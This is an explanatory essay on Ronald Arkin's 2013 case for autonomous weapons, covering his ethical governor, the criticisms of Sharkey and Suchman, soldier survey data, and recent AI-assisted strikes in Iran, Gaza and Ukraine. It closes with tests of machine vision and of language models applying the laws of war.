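# Ronald Arkin's case that autonomous weapons could better protect non-combatants

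## What Arkin argued in 2013

In July 2013 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that it was too early to outlaw autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once they have a task. His reason, given in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, was that it "may be possible" to build military robots that eventually cause fewer civilian casualties and less damage to property than human troops do. A non-combatant is anyone whom the laws of war protect from attack, whether a civilian taking no part in the fighting or a fighter who is wounded or has surrendered.

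Arkin directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He worked mostly on the control of mobile robots and wrote a textbook on the subject, *Behavior-Based Robotics* (1998), before turning to weapons in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He disclosed on the essay's first page that the US Army Research Office had funded part of the research behind it.

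Arkin used "autonomy" as roboticists do, to mean that a machine can pick out and engage a target by itself after someone has given it the job. He did not mean free will or moral agency, as philosophers do, and he held that because such a machine is not a moral agent, a human being must always answer for its use. His definition includes weapons already in service, such as anti-tank mines and Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles. His opponents used a narrower definition. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, classes Phalanx as merely automatic, because it runs through a preset sequence in a structured setting, and states that "fully autonomous weapons" do not yet exist. Arkin and Human Rights Watch were therefore partly talking about different machines when he wrote that it was too late to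 prevent autonomous weapons and the group wrote that there was still time for a preemptive ban (a permanent prohibition adopted before a weapon is in general use).

### The rules a robot would have to follow

Arkin judged both robots and soldiers by international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, which limits whom and what armed forces may attack and how.

The most basic rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants from non-combatants and attack only combatants. Human Rights Watch illustrated the difficulty with the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might detect one person running towards it and two armed individuals. When fighters wear no uniform, attackers often have to identify them by conduct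 alone, which requires judging people's intentions.

Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both are forecasts, so an attack's legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand, not on how many civilians died. Suppose an aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city. Traffic is moving around him, a school bus may turn into the street, and his death may be worth a great deal to the attacker this week but little next month. Before firing, a person or a machine has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of killing him.

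Military necessity permits only the force needed to defeat the enemy, and it never excuses breaking the other rules. Shooting a soldier who has surrendered exceeds that limit, and the Geneva Conventions forbid it in any case.

Under the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899, people keep the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. A robot could pass every test of performance and still violate the clause if enough people find the idea of it intolerable. Arkin conceded that one could argue this, but thought it would be difficult until IHL lawyers agree on what the clause's wording means. Human Rights Watch had already used a survey he helped run to make the argument. More than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life, in open warfare or in covert operations. Because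 the sample was small, Arkin treated the result as descriptive, so it shows that some people object, but not how widespread the objection is.

### How the dispute stood by July 2013

Organised opposition to autonomous weapons was nearly four years old when the essay appeared. In September 2009 Noel Sharkey, professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow (Asaro, 2012, *On banning autonomous weapon systems*). Their *Mission Statement* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2009) asked for international discussion of a prohibition and of lesser measures, such as limits on the range of robotic weapons.

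The subject reached a wider public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a fifty-page report that ended by calling for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* named Arkin and described his "ethical governor", a software component that checks a robot's proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks the action if it breaks one.

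Two days later, too soon for it to have been a reply, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that select their own targets under human supervision could defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, but could not select people as targets. Without supervision, an autonomous weapon could use only non-lethal means such as electronic jamming, and only against equipment. Anything beyond that needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called this the first policy of its kind in any country and "in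 effect a moratorium", that is, a temporary halt, though one that senior officials could waive. Arkin read it in much the same way. (The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced the 2012 text.)

On 9 April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked states to declare national moratoria on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) set out Arkin's case alongside the objections to it and did not dismiss it. On 23 April the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in London with *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Human Rights Watch (2013) reports that it was the coalition's first coordinator. On 30 May states discussed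 Heyns's report at the Human Rights Council, their first discussion of the weapons in any international forum, as Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) records.

Arkin published his essay in the July issue (No. 137) of *AISB Quarterly*, the newsletter of a British society for artificial intelligence research. The previous issue had carried an attack on his work, *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), in which Sharkey and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology at Lancaster University, called for a global ban and objected, among other things, to the moral vocabulary Arkin used for his software. Arkin named neither of them but listed Sharkey's committee among the groups asking for a ban, along with Human Rights Watch and the British organisation Article 36.

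Sharkey was by then a campaigner as well as an academic critic. He chaired the committee he had helped to found, and Article 36's *Media Advisory* (2013) lists him among the speakers at the campaign's launch. He had also reviewed *Losing Humanity* for technical accuracy before it came out, and the report quotes him repeatedly on what robots cannot do. So when Sharkey and Human Rights Watch agree on a technical point, their judgments are not independent.

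### The five premises

Arkin did not number his steps. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. War will continue, and some soldiers will keep breaking its laws.
2. Machines can lack several of the causes of those breaches.
3. In narrow situations, engineers can make machines follow IHL.
4. If machines then follow it better than soldiers do, using them saves non-combatant lives and may even be a moral duty.
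5. Only research can show whether this is possible, so a ban now is premature.

Arkin relied on military writing about atrocities for his first premise. The causes he drew from it include revenge after heavy losses, contempt for the enemy, frustration, the youth of the troops, poor training, weak leadership, unclear orders, pressure for a high body count and the lack of a clearly defined enemy. He expressed great respect for soldiers and put much of the blame on conditions "under which no human being was ever designed to function". He also said that peace is always preferable to war, and that his argument applies only once restraint has failed. He was comparing a war fought with robots to the same war fought by people alone. That comparison does not cover the worry that robots might make wars more frequent. He listed this worry among the counterarguments and referred readers to his other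 writings for an answer.

The second premise has to say "several" rather than "all". Revenge, contempt and frustration are states of mind that nobody has to build into a robot, but unclear orders and pressure for a body count come from the people in charge, who would still be there. Arkin gave six reasons to expect fewer casualties, including robots' lack of fear and their faster handling of information.

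The argument needs a third step because a machine without anger may still shoot the wrong person. Here Arkin used the idea of bounded morality, a term he took from the book *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A machine with bounded morality keeps to moral standards only within the narrow situations its designers had in mind, so they don't have to reproduce all of a person's moral abilities. Heyns gave the example of a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield, which might well satisfy the law, while one that must tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Arkin's evidence was modest. His laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation, which he described as "baby-steps". He saw no fundamental scientific barrier to doing better, but this was a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration.

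Under the fourth premise, a robot has to break the law less often than the soldiers who would otherwise do the job. Arkin added that it must also do the job no worse. He based the duty to use such robots on an analogy with precision-guided bombs. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, that armed forces were morally bound to use these bombs in cities, where less accurate ones would kill more civilians. Arkin reasoned that the same duty should extend to robots if they turned out to be the more discriminating weapon, and he thought it contradictory for Human Rights Watch to demand a ban before anyone had found out whether they were.

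Only the last premise concerns policy. Arkin wrote that saying nobody can build such machines does not make it true, and he pointed to submarines, supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars as counterexamples. The campaign wanted to prohibit development as well as use, so its ban would have covered the research he was defending. The premise is only that robots might outperform soldiers and that the question is worth researching. Showing that no robot can do so today does not refute Arkin, who said the same himself. An opponent would need to show that no robot ever could, or that waiting to find out would do too much harm. They could also argue, along the lines Heyns set out, that letting a machine decide whom to kill is wrong in itself, however competent the machine is.

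Arkin also objected that a ban would be unenforceable, but this objection does not depend on the five premises.

### The limits Arkin set

Arkin thought the goal of better protecting non-combatants was attainable, but "not soon and not easily". He did not think the weapons would ever be perfectly ethical. The unsolved problems he listed included telling targets apart on the spot and recognising fighters who are out of action through wounds or surrender. He wanted armies to introduce the weapons step by step, in narrow military situations and alongside human soldiers. He warned that without suitable precautions, robots could add to the violations that soldiers already commit.

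He also said that the weapons were not meant for the wars of the day, which he described as typically counterinsurgencies against irregular forces who often live among civilians. He had in mind wars between states. This restriction weakens the argument more than the others do, because his own list of the causes of war crimes includes the lack of a clearly defined enemy, and the enemy is hardest to define in a counterinsurgency. Yet near the end of the essay he recommended robots particularly for situations in which soldiers are more likely to break the law. The two statements are compatible, since soldiers commit crimes in wars between states too, but together they limit the promised benefit to fewer situations than the opening claim suggests. Human Rights Watch had noted that the countries likely to field such weapons first, among them the United States and Israel, had mostly been fighting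 counterinsurgencies.

Arkin wrote that he was "not averse" to a ban and would accept the removal of autonomous weapons from the battlefield if international society saw fit. In the meantime, he supported a moratorium of the sort Heyns had proposed. A military ethics journal reprinted the essay as Arkin (2014), and he later shortened it for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. He moved the remark about not being averse to a ban from the last third of the original to the second sentence of the short version.

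## Would robots harm fewer civilians than soldiers do?

Arkin took most of his figures on how soldiers treat civilians from a single survey, known as MHAT IV. The US Army Surgeon General's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. The survey was the first in its series to include questions about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

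*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin's 2010 article, lists twelve of the survey's findings. About a tenth of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants by damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was not necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops would have treated all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to obtain important information. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people as calmer ones.

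Most of these answers are about attitudes. A marine who would permit torture has not necessarily tortured anyone, and the Army's acting Surgeon General credited good leadership with keeping such thoughts from becoming acts. As for the answers about conduct, the true rate could be higher than a tenth, because troops may hide what they did and the phrase "when it was not necessary" let them decide whether their own actions were justified. But AP reported that officials had picked the units with the most exposure to combat, so the rate for the whole force was probably lower. The published figures also disagree. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give 44% as the share of soldiers in MHAT IV who would report such a killing, while Arkin's number implies 55%.

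The survey is good evidence that some soldiers break the rules and that many would keep quiet about it, which is enough to support the first premise. But it is poor evidence of how many civilians die as a result, because none of the findings Arkin listed covers killings by the respondents themselves. It also comes from a counterinsurgency, a kind of war Arkin said his robots were not meant for.

Training can change these figures. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq discussed ethical dilemmas with their troops, using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared answers from 397 soldiers before the training with answers from 421 about three months after it. The share admitting needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person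 rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. The fall in hitting and kicking, from 6.1% to 3.3%, could be due to chance. The training was not randomly assigned, so something else may have caused the improvements, although in the Army's wider 2007 survey conduct got worse with time in Iraq.

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, had argued that armies should spend their money on training and monitoring of this kind instead of on "hopeware". He also pointed out that soldiers' misconduct does not show that machines would behave any better. He was right about the logic, because the survey provides a baseline that a robot would have to improve on but no evidence of how a robot would behave.

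### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin gave six reasons for his second premise, that machines can lack several causes of misconduct. Some of these reasons follow from the nature of machines, but others depend on what the machine's owner wants.

A robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could kill him, but a robot can wait, and its commander can sacrifice it. However, someone has to choose how long the robot waits. An army that is short of robots, or that has placed them beside its own infantry as Arkin recommended, has reasons to let them shoot early.

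Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors than people, including acoustic and seismic detectors and radar that works through walls. Whether this forecast holds depends on what equipment an army buys. Such sensors could detect a man behind a wall, but that would not establish whether he is a fighter.

Robots' lack of fear and anger is the most certain of the six advantages Arkin claims for them, but it is worth less than it seems, because weapons without emotions, such as landmines, still kill civilians. A Pentagon official once praised robots for never being hungry or afraid and never forgetting their orders, and Sharkey remarked that the same is true of a landmine and his washing machine.

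Soldiers under stress may also bend new information to fit what they already believe, a habit called "scenario fulfilment". On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's instruments showed it climbing, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. The captain ordered the crew to fire, and all 290 people on board the airliner died. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls that later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. A computer comparing altitude readings would not have misread them because of stress. But a program can make a similar error if its designers let an early classification or an old database outweigh later evidence. Arkin wrote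 only that robots "need not be vulnerable" to the problem, so designers would still have to prevent it.

Machines have a clearer advantage in speed. Software can combine reports from many sensors and informants faster than any person can before a shot is fired. The machine's owner decides whether to use the time saved to check each target again or to attack more targets.

Finally, robots working alongside soldiers could record and report abuses, and their presence might deter some. Many troops told the Army they would not report a comrade, so robots could expose abuses that would otherwise go unreported, but only if commanders want the reports.

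Much of this does not require an autonomous weapon. A drone pilot in Nevada is also out of danger, a human gunner can use the same radar, and a camera can record abuses without being attached to a weapon. Arkin partly answered this point by citing press reports that faulted drone crews for the deaths of Afghan civilians. Those crews had used bad judgment even though they were in no danger. Autonomy itself adds a faster shot and removes the person who might be angry or careless at the moment of firing.

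Replacing soldiers with robots does not remove the people who give the orders. In his 2010 article, Arkin listed motives for killing civilians, taken from a book by Hugo Slim, and called them alien to artificial intelligence. The list includes revenge and lust for power, but also strategies such as punishing a population into compliance, killing because it helps win the war, and eliminating people who might become fighters later. A commander who adopts one of these strategies can order a machine without motives to carry it out.

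### Does compassion protect civilians?

Human Rights Watch accepted that robots would not feel fear or rage, but objected that they would not feel pity either. One of its examples is the mother running after her children and their toy guns. In another, a child points a gun at a soldier. Shooting may be lawful, but a soldier who thinks of his own children might hold fire and try to capture the child. In the last, a dictator orders troops to fire on their own people, which even hardened soldiers may refuse to do but robots would not.

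Arkin's side can answer the first two cases. A robot that shoots only when someone shoots at it would spare the mother without understanding her. An army could also order its robots to back away from an armed child, provided they can recognise one. The army would risk only the cost of a robot, whereas a soldier who backs away risks his life. Arkin went further and claimed that a robot made to follow the laws of war strictly "does exhibit compassion". Sharkey replied that this is like calling his refrigerator compassionate because it never stopped his children from taking food. Sharkey made the better argument, but Arkin's case does not depend on robots being compassionate, since the mother is safe if the robot holds its fire for any reason.

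The objection that a dictator could turn these robots on civilians is harder to answer. Soldiers can refuse an order to attack civilians, but a determined owner can leave out any restraint that designers might build into a robot. Arkin mentioned giving robots the right to refuse an order and foresaw that armies might be reluctant to allow it. A government planning a massacre would not allow it at all. His argument therefore works best for armies that already try to obey the law.

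It is hard to know how often compassion saves anyone, because decisions not to shoot are rarely recorded. Before the training in Warner and colleagues' brigade, 5.0% of soldiers said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating a non-combatant, while 8.6% had witnessed such mistreatment. Arkin's own article cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Arkin took this as a sign of a missing "offensive spirit", and historians have since disputed the number. But if it is even roughly right, many men were reluctant to kill, and Human Rights Watch feared losing this restraint.

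### Harm per attack and harm per war

The fourth premise is that better compliance with the law would mean fewer dead non-combatants. This may not follow, because the rule of proportionality allows some civilian deaths. A weapon that never broke the law could still kill a great many civilians if its owner used it often enough.

Total civilian deaths equal the number of wars a country fights, times the number of attacks it makes in each war, times the number of civilians killed per attack. The numbers below are invented. They describe one country over twenty years, on the assumption that robots cut the deaths per attack by 40%.

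| Who fights | Wars | Attacks per war | Civilian deaths per attack | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Robots, same wars and attacks | 2 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 600 |
| Robots, one extra war | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 900 |
| Robots, one extra war and more attacks in each | 3 | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1,080 |

In this example, the robots no longer save lives overall if the number of attacks over the twenty years rises by more than two thirds. Neither the extra war nor the extra attacks would be enough alone.

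Human Rights Watch thought autonomous weapons were likely to increase total harm to civilians, because leaders who need not fear for their own troops would find it easier to go to war. It cited experts such as Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, who judged that drones had already had this effect. Those drones had human pilots, so the worry applies to remote warfare in general, but autonomy could add to it by removing another limit, the number of trained operators. Arkin's 2010 article set the matter aside because it dealt mainly with conduct during war, not with how wars begin. He could answer that faster attacks might end a war sooner and so reduce the total harm.

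The American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 gives that answer little support so far. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence and helps choose targets. O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, yet the fighting was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. But nobody can tell from this one war how long it would have lasted with slower targeting.

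### What recent wars show

Maven recommends targets to people, who then decide, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Its record is relevant to Arkin's claims that machines can process information quickly and without emotion, but not to what happens when a machine attacks by itself.

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to the press and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the site, while David Petraeus, a retired general,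 believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November, so this remains his opinion.

If the officials are right, Minab resembles the *Vincennes* more than Arkin would have hoped, because an old belief about a building went uncorrected until the missiles hit, and fear or anger need not have played any part. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths like these often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies current practice can speed up the error. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. The US command responsible for the region has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

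In April 2024 the magazine +972 published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of how the army used Lavender, an AI system, to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of them said that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, that the army knew roughly a tenth of the names were wrong, and that it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, people decided how many civilian deaths to accept, and better software would not have lowered that number.

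*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake made without any AI by Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which supports Arkin on the value of fusing information. But he wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, and would consider autonomous weapons only in simpler settings such as the open ocean. His story also shows a limit of the second premise, because he relied on sources that agreed but were wrong, and a calm machine with the same evidence might have fired too.

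The clearest case involving weapons that attack by themselves comes from Ukraine, where a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which retells an investigation by The New York Times, the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with stored images of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target. They believe an operator sends the drone towards a place, such as a petrol station, and near the end the drone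 picks out an object there, such as a propane tank.

This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral, although the American reporters did see the wreckage of two similar drones. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who co-founded Sharkey's committee, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the petrol station and the type of object to hit. He told Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that older missiles can do as much. The drone would count as autonomous under Arkin's broad definition, and its lack of anger did not protect the people standing at the city petrol station where it was sent. But the attack does not test his hypothesis, because he was writing about machines built to hold their fire, and nothing in the reports suggests that this one was.

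None of these accounts compares the civilian harm done by autonomous weapons with the harm done by weapons under human control. That comparison would require counting the attacks of each kind as well as the deaths, matching the attacks by target and surroundings, and including the occasions when a soldier or a machine held fire. Meduza notes that no one has reported deaths from Ukraine's own tests of autonomous targeting in Crimea, but without the number of attacks, this is weak evidence about how safe those weapons are. Lewis made the same complaint about AI in military operations generally, arguing that armed forces that do not assess its effects cannot tell whether it is making things better or worse.

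## Can the laws of war be programmed into a weapon?

Years before the reports from Iran, Gaza and Ukraine, Arkin designed software called the ethical governor to check a weapon's attacks against the laws of war. None of those reports describes a weapon that does this. With two students at Georgia Tech, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, he built a prototype and ran it on a simulated drone. Arkin (2009) told the US Army Research Office in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that the aim was to give a robot an artificial "conscience". The prototype is the most concrete evidence he offered for his third premise, that engineers can make machines follow IHL in narrow situations.

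### How the governor reaches a decision

The governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the hardware that fires its weapons. Its name comes from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns the information from the robot's sensors and maps into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is near a hospital". The perception software also labels each possible target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a number for its certainty. If that number is below a threshold that people chose before the mission, the robot may not fire.
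2. It checks every prohibition. Some prohibitions encode the laws of war, and nobody can change them without a special two-key permission. Others encode the rules of engagement, an army's orders on when its troops may use force in a particular mission. One prohibition that applies is enough to block the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation. At least one rule must require the attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise the governor blocks it.
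4. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries the positions from which the drone could release it. It discards any position that breaks a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected death and damage. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon.
5. It permits the attack with the weapon and position it has found, or blocks the attack if no combination passes.

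The governor permits an attack only if the certainty that the target is a combatant is at or above a set threshold, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected collateral damage does not exceed the amount allowed for a target of that military necessity.

The limit L(n) came from a table, whose values the designers called "purely hypothetical":

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
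|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

People filled in this table beforehand and decided how necessary each kind of target was. The program therefore looks up their answer and never weighs civilian lives against military advantage itself. For a target at level 5, the table sets no limit, and only the prohibitions apply.

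### The funeral and the convoy

In both published demonstrations, the simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. It could attack only inside marked zones, where the targets had a military necessity value of 2. The designers set the control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In one demonstration, the drone found enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. That rule does not cover mourners, so the same funeral in a field might not have triggered it. The written rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but the designers coded it to forbid attacks on anything near cultural property. This is more cautious, and it means someone had to choose what distance counts as near.

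In the other scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and the rule about convoys required it. The bomb had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, against 20% for a missile (again, invented figures), so the governor evaluated the bomb first. It rejected release positions from which the blast would damage either building, then found one that spared both. It permitted the attack, although the people in the taxi might die. The program did not work out whether a small convoy was worth their lives, because the table already allowed low collateral damage at level 2.

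In each demonstration, the drone had identified its targets correctly. The designers said they were relying on the "major assumption" that robots will one day be able to tell targets apart accurately despite the confusion of battle. The demonstrations show that the logic works when its inputs are correct, but they are no evidence that a real drone could supply those inputs.

### Sharkey's and Suchman's objections

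Sharkey called the governor a "back-end system" that depended on perception software nobody had built, and said it could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". He went too far in adding that it had no inference engine, since the prototype contained a logic interpreter, although the interpreter could draw inferences only from the statements it received.

Sharkey doubted that the missing software would be available soon. He wrote that sensors could detect a human being but not much more, and that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. The Israeli Harpy, a flying weapon that dives onto radar transmitters, compares each signal with a database of friendly ones. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

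Even with better sensors, a weapon would need a definition of what to look for. A programmer has to spell out every element of that definition, and Sharkey found no legal definition of a civilian precise enough for this. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol to the conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

He divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to minimize collateral damage. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". If an attack takes place near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Arkin's search over weapons and release positions addresses the easy problem, but his table takes the answer to the hard one as given.

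Sharkey also objected to the names Arkin gave his software. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for labels, such as UNDERSTAND, that describe what programmers hope a program does. McDermott suggested using the name G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that the program understood. Arkin's component for modelling guilt consists of a number, V_guilt, which rises whenever people report that the robot appears to have broken a rule. Once the number passes a fixed maximum, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and thought "weapons disabler" a more neutral name. A weapon that shuts down after repeated errors could well protect civilians, but it has no awareness of having done wrong. In Arkin's own survey, 49% of participants thought guilt would be useful in a military robot, but they probably meant something other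 than a counter.

Suchman joined the criticism as co-author of *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*. Much of the article repeats Sharkey's, but it adds the question of how a programmer could specify "humaneness" and then match it to situations that nobody can list in advance. It also borrows Peter Asaro's point that rules of engagement mix law with politics, public relations and strategy, and often seem vague to the soldiers who receive them. A programmer has to choose one interpretation of a vague order before the mission, instead of interpreting it on the spot as a soldier can.

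Arkin did not answer these points one by one in his July essay. He allowed that other approaches might work far better than his own, and otherwise relied on his forecast that no fundamental scientific barrier stood in the way. His idea of bounded morality is a partial answer to Suchman, because an army that restricts where and against what it uses the weapon will face fewer unforeseen situations, as long as conditions there stay as the designers expected.

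### What machines can recognise now

Sharkey's complaint about sensors concerned the technology of 2012. The objection about defining a civilian is also partly out of date, because recognition software now learns categories from thousands of labelled pictures and programmers no longer have to write out a definition. But somebody still has to decide who gets which label, and a person's status can depend on facts that no picture contains, such as the intentions of the frightened mother in Human Rights Watch's example. Better cameras will not solve the hard proportionality problem, because it concerns the nature of the judgment.

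In 2012 Sharkey thought the next fifty years might bring "some limited sensory and visual discrimination" in narrow circumstances. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be impossible to compute, though he allowed that a surprise could change his mind. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense has nonetheless used machine vision in targeting since 2021, including to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

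Public tests give some idea of how well such software works. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small detector on 1,700 drone photographs of tanks, artillery, soldiers and other military targets. They altered the pictures to imitate night vision, thermal cameras, and haze and blur. In simulated haze, the detector found 56% of the objects, and 62% of its detections were right. On plain grey pictures, it found 67% of the objects, and 73% of its detections were right. A larger model might well do better. More importantly, the test didn't measure whether the detector could tell soldiers from civilians, because its seven categories include "soldier" but not "civilian".

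Whether a machine can find people at all depends heavily on the setting. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) cites a trial in which a drone with a cheap onboard computer, flying planned routes, found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alarm. It also cites tests on pictures from a real police search, taken from about 300 metres above a forest, in which fewer than 3.5% of the detections by one type of software were correct.

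Low scores like this are common when the thing being detected is rare, and this matters for distinction. Suppose software classifies people correctly 95% of the time, and 20 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters. It will mark 19 fighters and 49 civilians for attack. In an area with 900 soldiers and 100 civilians, the same software will mark 855 soldiers and 5 civilians. The numbers are invented, but they support Arkin's decision to exclude counterinsurgency.

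Accuracy can also fall during a war. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) points out that software trained on one uniform may fail when the enemy changes uniforms. Newer general-purpose models can give reasons for their classifications, but the reasons may be poor. In a simulation from *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small commercial models had to distinguish civilian from hostile drones in pictures, and each misclassified at least one. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified one drone as harmless because of its camera housing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the same drone as hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards".

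Machines therefore already recognise military equipment well enough for armies to use them, far sooner than Sharkey's timescale suggested. None of these tests measured whether machines can tell combatants from civilians.

### How well AI models apply the law

Sharkey had also said that robots lacked common-sense reasoning. Large language models now have enough of it for researchers to test them on legal dilemmas written in ordinary prose, which Arkin's logic interpreter could not have processed.

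Language models usually refuse to help break the laws of war when the violation is obvious. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment with eight models and 322 requests for plain breaches of these laws, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and GPT-4o refused over 98%.

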